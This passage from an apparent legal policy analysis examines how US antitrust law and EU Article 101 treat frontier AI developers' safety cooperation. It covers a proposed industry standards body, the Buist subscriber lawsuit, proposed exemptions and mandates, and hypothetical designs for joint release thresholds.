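None of these functions is a release threshold, and nothing in the reported plan would limit how fast a member develops its models. But SAFA could create a threshold almost by accident if its members agreed that every model must pass a third-party test before deployment, because a failed test would then keep a product off the market. Even a test with no pass mark could delay a release if members agreed to wait for the result and there weren't enough testers.

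Antitrust lawyers have paid too little attention to the third function. A developer that promises on its own to test whether its models help with biological weapons has made a unilateral decision, which Section 1 does not cover. When SAFA turns several such promises into one practice that all its members accept, the members have an agreement. Even if the tests stay the same, a member can no longer decide alone to replace one it considers slow or useless, unless SAFA's rules allow it.

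Control over auditors could be just as valuable. If SAFA required auditors to have five years of experience with frontier models, most qualified auditors would be former employees of its members, because hardly anyone outside the largest developers would have that experience. An outside developer that needed an audit to win a government contract might then have to show its unreleased model to people with close ties to its competitors. Requiring a practical exam instead would test the same skill and let more people qualify.

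SAFA's planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted further tests in addition to the center's. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the testing.

Membership was also undecided. According to 李, the planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or the many developers of open models, which anyone can download. These developers could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA would write. Some people in the industry feared that this would create a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little say over the rules.

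That fear has some basis, but it depends on how SAFA could make non-members do anything, and Stan notes that the planners had not set out its enforcement powers. A private body cannot order an outsider to take a test, but it could publish a list of untested models, or large customers and insurers could start to demand its approval. Publishing an accurate list would be fairly easy to defend. If the members persuaded cloud companies to refuse service to developers of untested models, however, an excluded developer would have a plausible boycott claim.

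The planners were also looking for people who would give SAFA some independence. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Others under discussion for senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

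Well-known outsiders would not change SAFA's legal position much if the three founders could still dismiss them, set the budget or rewrite the rules. Christiano's seat on the foundation's board would also need care, because it connects him to one of the companies SAFA would judge.

### The stalled order and the September accord

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

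The White House had asked the companies for the kind of joint action that antitrust law examines most closely, without offering them any protection for it. Its request also helps explain why they modelled SAFA on FINRA but gave it no supervisor. They may have intended SAFA to be temporary, until an official body could take over. Critics doubted such arrangements. Bill Gates said that month that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

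The administration changed its approach on September 29. Trump signed an executive order that day to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", under the heading "Ushering in Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House also announced a voluntary accord that day, with four layers of controls and audits. The accord gave the federal government a visible role in frontier AI safety again, but not the power to approve or reject a private body's rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's.

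Audits soon became the most urgent issue. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported on December 4 in "The strongest AI bills yet" that the administration's Super Intelligence Force had a December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors. SAFA might not exist by then, so these auditors could start work before it has defined who is qualified. SAFA could then base its requirements on what the first audits showed, but its members might already be paying the auditors whose qualifications they were about to judge.

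### Whether official encouragement protects the developers

Government encouragement does not by itself make an agreement between competitors lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to stop prices falling. The companies pointed out that federal officials had known about such buying and encouraged it. The Supreme Court replied that officials who "winked at" the programmes could not have given anyone immunity, because Congress had laid down a formal way to get approval and the companies had not used it.

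The White House's request to the three AI developers looks similar. It may have been explicit, but Congress had not given the White House the power to exempt them from Section 1. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the slowdown case make the same argument about Amodei's proposed waiver. They say that no waiver existed, Congress had passed no exemption, and no agency had compelled the companies to act.

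The September accord is a little harder to classify, because a company can make promises to a government without promising anything to its competitors. Four car makers did something like this when they accepted California's emissions targets, and the Justice Department closed its inquiry into them without taking action. If each AI developer decided for itself whether to sign the accord, its signature is weak evidence of an agreement with the others. But if the developers first agreed among themselves how strict the controls should be, a plaintiff would focus on those discussions.

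The accord's voluntary status does not help the companies either. If a federal order required them to comply, they could argue that the government, rather than a private agreement, caused the restraint. Because they were free to refuse, each would instead have to explain why it made the same choice as its competitors.

Official encouragement still has some practical value. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute companies for doing what the White House asked them to do, and a jury may be less likely to see a plan as a cartel if officials announced it on a public website. But private plaintiffs can sue without the Justice Department's help, as subscribers did in the first case, and they generally have four years to sue for damages. An agreement made in late 2026 could therefore face a lawsuit as late as 2030, when a different president will be in office.

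### The subscribers' complaint

Charles Buist, Nick Spetsas, Cheyenne Hunt and Christine Bullock filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on September 18. Buist and Spetsas are attorneys in Florida, Hunt is also a lawyer, and Bullock lives in California. All four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent every paid subscriber to those services in the United States, and they are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

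The plaintiffs allege a horizontal agreement to slow the rate at which Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google improve competing products. Stan quotes the complaint's description of the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* likewise describes the companies as accused of "publicly agreeing". In the plaintiffs' view, Amodei's essay was the proposal, and the other executives' responses on the same day were the acceptance. Lehane's statement three days later confirmed that at least three of the companies were working together.

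The plaintiffs have neither a leaked email nor a witness who was in the room, the kinds of evidence antitrust plaintiffs usually want. According to Stan, they rely entirely on press reports and public statements by named executives. The companies can hardly deny that the statements were made, but anyone can read them in full, including the parts that help the defence.

The plaintiffs also use the companies' caution against them. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a waiver, and the plaintiffs treat this as proof that he knew the conduct was coordination. They treat Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as proof of intent. This is the least persuasive part of their case. People often ask for legal clarity about conduct that turns out to be lawful, and if asking counted as evidence of guilt, careful companies would stop asking. Altman's remark is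 also ambiguous, because he wanted to begin work on giving the public confidence in AI safety and did not say that this would involve developing models more slowly.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. This concession does little to weaken their case, because the Supreme Court held in the engineers' case that a sincere belief in the dangers of competition is no defence. They also accept that competitors may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption, so their case does not conflict with the rule that protects joint petitions to the government. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, shares the fear of losing control of AI, but argues that private agreements among profit-seeking companies would increase that risk.

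The companies did not immediately comment on the suit when the Associated Press asked. They will probably argue that there was no agreement, that they were urging the government to act and that no subscriber has lost anything. No ruling in the case was known by early December 2026.

### What a plausible agreement requires

The most obvious first step for the companies is to ask the judge to dismiss the case before considering the evidence. To avoid dismissal, the complaint must meet the standard set in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), another subscriber lawsuit.

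After a 1996 law opened local telephone markets to competition, the regional telephone companies stayed out of one another's territories. Customers sued, alleging that the companies had agreed not to compete. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the customers had not alleged enough for the case to proceed. The companies might have made such an agreement, but each might also have decided on its own that expansion wasn't worth the money. They had recently been monopolies, and it would have been natural for each to stay in its own territory and expect the others to do the same.

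A judge applying *Twombly* assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they suggest an agreement. The plaintiffs don't have to show that an agreement is more likely than not, but the judge dismisses the case if the facts fit independent decisions just as well. The Court set this standard because the next stage, discovery, forces companies to search and hand over huge numbers of internal documents. That can cost so much that a defendant will pay to settle a weak claim.

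That case also involved a chief executive's public remark. The head of Qwest, one of the telephone companies, had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might be a way to "turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right," which sounds as if he was keeping to an agreement not to compete. The majority pointed out that he had also given a business reason for staying out, and that a judge may read the whole article when a complaint quotes only part of it. The judge in the AI case can likewise read all of Amodei's essay.

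Plaintiffs often rely on plus factors to argue that parallel conduct plausibly reflects an agreement, as the states did against BlackRock, but the U.S. Department of Justice has pointed out that courts do not always require them. Plaintiffs can also point to an invitation to act together and a course of conduct that shows acceptance.

Its example is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from charging less than 25 cents for films that had first played in his own, and from showing those films in double bills. The distributors then imposed these terms in several cities. No witness described a conversation among them, but each knew that the others had received the same request, and each would have risked losing business by acting alone. The Supreme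 Court held that this was enough to infer an agreement.

### How the complaint measures up

The AI subscribers' complaint is more specific than the telephone customers' complaint in *Twombly*, which gave no specific time, place or person for the alleged conspiracy. The subscribers' complaint includes a date, four named executives, an invitation that used the word "coordination", and private talks, which OpenAI confirmed. The July statement also supports their case. In it, senior employees acknowledged that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone, so a slowdown by all four would be hard to explain as four separate business decisions.

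They may also cite Judge Kernodle's ruling in *Texas v. BlackRock* that a shared moral purpose can be a plus factor. But a Texas district judge's ruling does not bind a district judge in California, and the plaintiffs in *BlackRock* alleged several years of similar conduct.

The AI complaint seems to lack conduct comparable to that in *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors accepted the manager's invitation by changing their contracts. The AI subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay, which left almost no time for anyone to develop a model more slowly, let alone for customers to notice. Their case depends on reading the public responses as a completed agreement. Section 1 does not require competitors to carry out an agreement, but without any conduct to interpret, the claim rests entirely on a few ambiguous words.

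Amodei had proposed several things at once, so an executive who agreed with him might have meant that AI is advancing dangerously fast, that the government should permit more discussion, or that the executive's own company would slow down if the others did. Only the last is an agreement to restrain trade. The cinema manager had named a price, but the reported statements give no speed limit, list of affected models, or start or end date for the slowdown, so a company would have trouble knowing whether it had broken such a deal.

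A standards body is also a reasonable alternative explanation for the private talks. The reported plan for SAFA covers testing, incident reports and auditors, and companies can discuss all of these without agreeing on how fast to improve their products. In 2015, the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by buyers who alleged that guitar manufacturers had used trade association meetings to agree on rules against advertising low prices. The court held that taking part in meetings where competitors exchange information and advocate strategies does not in itself suggest an illegal agreement, and the judge in *Buist* has to follow that decision.

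The evidence is stronger against some defendants than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been in talks for weeks. SpaceXAI was not among the companies that OpenAI named, so the case against it may amount to little more than Musk's public agreement with an essay. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter analysis that ChatGPT wrote, describes the same difference. It concludes that the plaintiffs have a respectable argument for getting to discovery but have not proved a prohibited agreement, and that the decisive evidence would be internal messages, meeting agendas and release plans.

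That conclusion seems slightly generous to the plaintiffs. They have a good case that three of the companies agreed to act together, but a much weaker one that those companies agreed to slow down. A judge could dismiss the complaint for that reason but let the plaintiffs refile with more facts, as judges often do. They could already add that on September 23, five days after they sued, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (as Stan reported). If the other three companies announced similar decisions, the plaintiffs could argue that the conduct missing from their first complaint had now occurred. OpenAI would reply that it had made its own choice and explained it in public.

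An older case about airline baggage fees shows that public statements can help a lawsuit reach discovery, even if it later fails. In October 2008 the head of AirTran told investors that his airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but did not want to do so before its largest competitor in Atlanta. That competitor, Delta, announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, and the judge let the case go ahead. After years of discovery, the airlines won without a trial because the evidence was as consistent with independent decisions as with an agreement. The same could happen to AI developers, who would have to pay for years of discovery even if they won.

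Discovery would matter to SAFA even if the claim failed. The plaintiffs could request the working group's notes, including rejected drafts and remarks about competitors' unreleased models. A company that expected this might send fewer engineers and more lawyers to the meetings, or wait to join until the case was over.

### What subscribers would have lost

Subscribers allege an unusual harm, which is that they will pay the same price for products that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. According to the complaint, which Huamani quotes, the rivals agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". American antitrust law recognises worse quality as a form of harm, and European authorities fined car makers for agreeing to limit how well their cars would clean exhaust.

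Buist and the other AI subscribers also avoid the mistake that defeated X's case against its advertisers. X complained that its customers had collectively preferred its competitors. The subscribers are customers in the market where competition allegedly weakened, and antitrust law exists to prevent injuries such as overcharges and inferior products.

Measuring the loss would be much harder. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to a subscriber and an agreement delayed it for three months, so she lost $15. Ten million such subscribers would have lost $150 million, or $450 million after tripling. But the plaintiffs would have to prove that the model would have come out three months earlier without the agreement. Companies also delay models because of failed training runs, chip shortages or bad test results. And a slowdown agreed in September could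 hardly have caused a model to miss an August release date.

An injunction is a more realistic aim for such an early case, since a court can grant one against a threatened loss. But the judge would have to write an order that separates agreeing to slow down from discussing safety. If the order banned only coordinated limits on the pace of development, SAFA could still work on audits and incident reports. Banning all joint safety discussions would go well beyond the plaintiffs' stated objections.

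Competition from outside the group could weaken the plaintiffs' case in a trial under the rule of reason. Meta is not a defendant, and its chief executive opposed new regulation. If the other four slowed down while Meta did not, their subscribers could switch to Meta. The plaintiffs would have to show that models from Meta and other outsiders were not good enough to keep competitive pressure on the four. They would not need to if the court treated the alleged deal as a limit on output and applied the per se rule.

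### Public statements under Article 101

An EU authority could examine the same exchange of statements without waiting for a lawsuit. A company's announcement about its own plans does not normally infringe Article 101. But under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, rivals that answer one another's announcements may be working towards a common understanding. Amodei's essay and the three replies on the same day fit that description fairly well, although the replies would have to reveal something about what each company intended to do.

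The European Commission has acted on public announcements before, when it investigated 14 container shipping companies that regularly published the size of their next price increase several weeks ahead. Customers learned little from these notices, because they omitted the full price and the companies could change their minds, but competitors could see what each line hoped to charge. In 2016 the Commission closed the case after the companies promised to stop announcing increases in that form and to treat the full prices they did publish as binding maximums. It made no finding that they had broken the law.

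Whether an announcement is useful to customers would also matter for AI developers. If a developer publishes its own tests, the result at which it will hold a model back, and its reasons for choosing that level, buyers can use the information to compare products. If it announces that it will slow down provided its competitors do too, customers learn almost nothing about its next model, while competitors learn what they would have to do in return.

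## Guidance, exemption or public mandate: proposals to protect safety cooperation

AI developers that want to work together on safety without facing another suit like *Buist* can ask an antitrust agency for its opinion, ask Congress for an antitrust exemption, or ask the government to set the rules itself. Some existing laws also offer partial protection.

| Instrument | What developers get | Does it stop private lawsuits? | How soon |
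|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | An agency's current view of one plan | No | Often months |
| Research joint venture law | Rule of reason and single damages | No, but losing costs less | Now, with a contract and a notice |
| Standards body law | The same benefits for the body, but not for its participants | No | Now, if the body's procedures qualify |
| New agency guidelines | A general account of what the agencies accept | No | When the agencies publish them |
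| Schiff and Banks bill | An exemption for sharing and delays that address listed risks | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose | After Congress acts |
| Public mandate | A legal duty in place of an agreement | Mostly, for conduct the law requires | After Congress acts and an agency writes rules |

### Asking an agency first

To get a business review letter, companies describe their plan to the Justice Department. The department can say that it doesn't presently intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to say. Felstead cites a court ruling that a present intention not to act is not the same as future immunity. The FTC gives similar answers in its advisory opinions. Neither agency's answer binds a customer, an excluded competitor or a state attorney general.

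The Justice Department can also change its mind. In February 2015 it told the IEEE, an engineering association that develops the Wi-Fi standards, that it had no plans to challenge a new patent policy. In September 2020, under a different president, it said that its 2015 analysis was out of date and that the IEEE should consider changing the policy.

Reviews often take months, which Just Security calls too slow for urgent security problems. A developer that discovers a jailbreak that works on its competitors' models can't wait that long for permission to tell them. The delay matters less for a permanent arrangement such as SAFA, whose planners could have asked about their rules for auditors months before the launch. The agencies can also choose to speed up reviews. In March 2020, they said they would aim to answer requests about pandemic health projects within seven days of getting the necessary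 information.

Felstead found no legal obstacle to a request from AI developers. In 2025 he suggested that they might not have made one because the department, which has the power to prosecute them, could review their plan and then decline to state its intentions.

### The research and standards laws

Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of antitrust suits was slowing American technology. Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, even under state antitrust law. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a winning plaintiff can recover only its actual loss. Subscribers who proved a loss of $150 million would get about that amount instead of $450 million.

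The companies have 90 days after signing a written agreement to file the notice, which identifies the members and describes the venture's aims. The government then publishes a summary. Two developers that signed a contract to build a shared test for biological risks would probably qualify, because the Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results. An engineer who phones a competitor about a new jailbreak might not qualify, because the rule-of-reason protection applies only to people making or performing a contract.

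The Act has a more serious gap for joint release standards. Its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so Felstead doubts that the Act covers a coordinated pause. He proposes amending it to allow output limits that companies can link to reducing a specific risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

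In 2004 Congress extended the Act's benefits to standards development organisations. A body like ASME, which owed triple damages over a misleading letter about boilers, can now limit its liability to single damages. To qualify, its procedures must provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. SAFA would have trouble meeting these requirements if its three founders wrote the standards alone.

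The 2004 law also protects participating companies much less than it protects the organisation. A participant whose business is likely to benefit directly from a standard can still owe triple damages, even when the organisation owes only single damages. SAFA could therefore be well protected while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more money for a plaintiff to collect, remained exposed to triple damages.

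Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies that help provide for the national defence. Companies that carry out an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. However, the attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The president must also want the agreement, and this administration has shown little enthusiasm. It dismissed the developers' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

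Miller counts four existing routes to safety coordination, which differ in protection and oversight. The research law supports his view that developers already have room to cooperate, at least on joint testing. It offers much less to developers that want to jointly hold back products.

### Guidelines the agencies have not replaced

From 2000 to 2024, the agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors described "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume that a collaboration was lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts were close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier AI developers, because there are so few of them. New guidelines would have to depend more on what companies share than on their size.

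The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, partly because they did not address technologies such as AI. Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, but no draft was publicly known by early December.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked in the consultation for safe harbours for AI safety and security. The agencies kept their 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity when they withdrew the other guidelines. The institute argues that the statement was written for information such as threat signatures and network addresses, and doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data. It says clearer rules would let companies deal with these problems themselves and reduce the need for what it calls heavy-handed regulation.

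This is a strong case for guidance on security, but the proposed safe harbour for safety is too broad. It would include hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. Developers compete to make their models more accurate, so a joint standard on hallucinations could limit ordinary product quality, as the German car makers' agreement on AdBlue tanks did.

The institute would limit the safe harbours with conditions proposed by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel. He would exclude plain agreements on price or output, exchanges of sensitive information that a project does not need, and access rules that shut out others without a technical or investment reason. Guidance with those limits could help a company lawyer approve a call between two security researchers, but it probably would not cover a coordinated pause.

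### The Schiff and Banks bill

Just Security supports new guidance but argues that it would not be enough, because private plaintiffs and states could still sue. The same problem arose in cybersecurity, where companies remained uncertain after the 2014 statement. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts certain exchanges about cyber threats from antitrust law.

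On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that follows this model. The announcement, Sen. Schiff's office's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents it mainly as a way to fight distillation by foreign adversaries. But the text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt two kinds of conduct:

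- **Sharing:** Companies could exchange information or help one another to deal with a listed security risk.
- **Delay:** Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice.

The listed risks include theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with making weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control. The exemption for delays therefore covers much more than distillation, and could protect a coordinated pause or a joint release threshold based on biological weapons risk.

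An example in Just Security shows why developers might need it. An executive order asked companies to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Suppose several developers thought 90 days would be safer, but each feared losing two months of sales if it waited alone. Under current law, an agreement to wait together could look like a limit on output. The bill would let them notify the Justice Department and go ahead with the agreement.

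Companies could still be sued under the bill. Because the exemption is an affirmative defence, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a listed risk, with no more than an "insubstantial" part of their conduct serving another purpose. A plaintiff could dispute this by citing an email in which one executive welcomed the chance to save on computing costs. Judges can seldom settle motive before discovery, so the companies might win only after paying for the years of litigation they had hoped to avoid.

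The Justice Department could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose. It could also stop a sincere agreement by showing that the agreement would probably increase the listed risks overall. Those risks might increase if careful developers paused and a less careful competitor overtook them.

Just Security thinks the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. That seems too confident about the provisions on delay:

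- **No approval:** Developers would have to notify the Justice Department but not wait for its answer, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.
- **Secret notices:** The department would have to withhold the notices from the public, so customers might not find out that developers were holding models back together.
- **A gap on boycotts:** The bill states that the exemption for sharing does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but has no matching sentence for delays. A boycott might still fail the test of exclusive purpose, but Congress could easily remove the doubt.

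The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine cosponsors for its House companion, five Republicans and four Democrats. Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. No such exemption is known to have become law by early December 2026.

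Even an established exemption can be difficult to renew for unrelated reasons. ArcaMax reported in 2026 that Congress had not agreed on a long-term renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity law, partly because some politicians objected to the federal cybersecurity agency. An American exemption would also not change Article 101, so developers would still need to defend a joint delay in Europe.

### What changes when the government sets the rule

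Under a public mandate, a developer holds back a model because the law requires it to, and needs no agreement with its competitors. Felstead considers it clear that a legally required pause would not violate antitrust law. European courts take a similar view when legislation leaves companies no room to decide for themselves. A mandate can also bind developers that would not join a voluntary body, so the body's members lose less by being careful.

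Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced one such proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for large developers' safety frameworks, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. These frameworks describe how a developer assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to deploy a model.

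Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the department. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

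The summary mentions no antitrust exemption, and a developer would not need one to obey a suspension order. But suppose the secretary suspended one company's model for 45 days, and three competitors agreed among themselves to hold back similar models until the order expired. The order would not cover the competitors, and a customer could challenge their agreement under Section 1. The secretary could avoid this by making separate findings about their models and issuing separate orders.

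Private standards could also gain legal weight under the FRONTIER Act, because developers' frameworks would have to draw on widely accepted industry methods, which SAFA's founders might write. If the founders used those methods to exclude a competitor, the Act would not necessarily protect them, just as government adoption of the electrical code did not protect the steel companies. A court might find implied immunity if the department closely supervised SAFA's work, but the founders could not count on it.

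Other proposals rely on testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 the senators pressed for a vote on their AI bill.

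That month, other senators were discussing a more flexible rule that would let the commerce secretary ask for proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

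A broad duty to take reasonable steps gives developers less antitrust protection than a specific test. Each company can comply alone if the law names the test and the passing score, but if the law requires only reasonable care, the companies may be tempted to reach an agreement among themselves on what is reasonable.

### Disagreements about the facts

Felstead argues that US policy should change because competition may push developers to neglect safety while fear of antitrust law keeps them from helping one another. He proposes adapting the research law, copying the cybersecurity exemption or issuing new guidelines, while still enforcing antitrust law against price fixing and other cartel conduct. He argues that these changes are more realistic than a new regulatory system because they build on existing laws and policies.

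Others doubt that the legal obstacle is so large. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published anonymous replies from antitrust experts to questions about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One thought that a standards organisation could deal with safety under current law, and two recommended business review letters. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors, so the replies are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

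In the strongest of those arguments, one contributor warned that Congress could write rules into a statute that technology soon made obsolete, while agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. But that flexibility worries companies planning long projects. Another contributor pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the Washington Monthly, a political magazine. They call the developers' request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Some facts support their suspicion. According to Law360, the companies requested a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, but members of the Frontier Model Forum already share safety findings without one. Altman also said OpenAI did not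 need to wait for an exemption before starting work. An agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies' profits if it also kept smaller competitors from catching up.

The request for legal protection is less likely to be a mere pretext because Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in June 2023, more than three years before the slowdown debate, and guidance would not have given it immunity. Meserole's testimony about distillation also suggests that antitrust concerns limit discussions. But a company can sincerely want to reduce a danger and still ask for more legal protection than it needs.

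Developers could test these claims by sending the Justice Department a detailed plan and publishing the reply. If the department quickly approved a plan for sharing jailbreaks and test methods, the case for exempting that work would look much weaker. If it took six months or declined to answer, Just Security's complaint about uncertainty would be more convincing. Private plaintiffs might still sue after a favourable letter, but the letter would show how much of the problem the agencies could solve.

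### Disagreements about who should decide

Better evidence would not resolve every disagreement. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Its letter to Senate leaders, dated September 16, 2026, was published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups said that companies had repeatedly released products that endangered users and could not be trusted to write the rules. Someone who holds this view would object even to an exemption that worked perfectly, because companies would still set the standards.

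The Competitive Enterprise Institute prefers nearly the opposite. It trusts companies to reduce many risks together and sees cooperation as a way to avoid regulation. The institute likes voluntary promises because companies can decide how far to go, and ARI's coalition considers them too weak for the same reason.

One of the Chamber's contributors had a different objection, that antitrust agencies are experts in competition and should not weigh lost competition against gains in safety. The engineers' case may already prevent courts from doing so. If agencies could accept less competition for the sake of safety, other groups might ask them to do the same for their own social goals. A public mandate avoids that problem because Congress, rather than an antitrust agency, decides how much competition to give up.

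People also disagree about which mistake would be worse. If the government allows an unnecessary delay, customers wait months longer for better products and the leading companies may gain market power, but preventing a necessary delay could harm people outside the market on a much larger scale. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely may accept the Schiff and Banks bill despite its gaps, while someone who doubts the danger may see it as little more than permission to form a cartel.

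## Four designs for a joint release standard, tested against the law

None of the proposed protections is known to have become law, so developers that want a joint release standard now have to design one that is lawful without them. Its legality depends largely on details such as whether members have to follow a threshold or only consider it.

### A hypothetical market

In this invented example, three developers called Alder, Birch and Cedar have 30%, 25% and 20% of the market for frontier models. Several smaller developers share the other 25%. A test measures how much a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more help. The three are considering four designs:

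- Published results: An independent tester runs the test and publishes the scores. Each developer decides alone what to do about them.
- Shared method: The developers agree on how to run the test, but each sets its own release threshold.
- Recommended threshold: They jointly recommend holding back any model that scores above 50 until it has better safeguards. Nobody has to follow the recommendation.
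- Binding hold: They promise to hold any model that scores above 50 for 90 days. A member that releases early pays a penalty, and the members refuse to rent computing power to developers that won't join.

### The designs under Section 1

Publishing test results carries the least risk, because the competitors may not have agreed on anything. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each hire the tester separately, they have made no promises to one another. If they pay for it jointly, they have agreed on testing but not on what to sell. The main danger is timing, because a score published a month before launch would reveal Birch's plans to Alder and Cedar. The tester can avoid this by publishing each score on the day the model goes on sale. If all three then held back models with high scores, a plaintiff would need evidence beyond their similar conduct, since each could say that it feared bad publicity.

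A shared method is an agreement between competitors, but each developer still makes its own release decisions, so a court would very likely apply the rule of reason. The three developers have 75% of the market, which gives them enough power for a bad test to do damage. For example, if the method worked only on models that run on the developer's own servers, a company that lets customers download its model could never get a score. A shared method helps competition by letting buyers compare scores from different developers. It is hard to think of a less restrictive way to make scores comparable, provided that members can also run other tests.

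With a recommended threshold, the court would have to work out what the developers had actually agreed, because on paper they have only published advice. Suppose that over two years they produced 12 models that scored above 50 and held back every one, and that Cedar's staff complained when Birch considered an early release. The developers would then look like the car makers who policed one another's recycling claims. If they had released three of the 12 and explained why, the recommendation would look genuine.

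If a court saw the standard as only a recommendation, it would probably apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff could argue that publishing scores without a threshold would inform buyers just as well. The developers could reply that a buyer who knows no biology can't tell whether 50 is a dangerous score. This is one of their better arguments because it describes a benefit to competition and does not depend on safety.

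The binding hold faces serious antitrust problems. Three competitors have agreed to limit supply, which a court could condemn under the per se rule, and their refusal to rent computing power looks like a group boycott. If the court applied the rule of reason instead, the plaintiff could easily show that the customers of companies with 75% of the market had to wait. The developers could not defend the delay by arguing that it saved lives, because the Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence in the engineers' case.

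The fixed period also makes the hold harder to defend. If Alder's model scores 60 on March 1 and its engineers solve the problem by March 21, Alder still can't release it until May 30. A rule that ended the hold when the model passed a second test would give the same protection and let customers have the model 70 days sooner.

### The EU conditions for standards agreements

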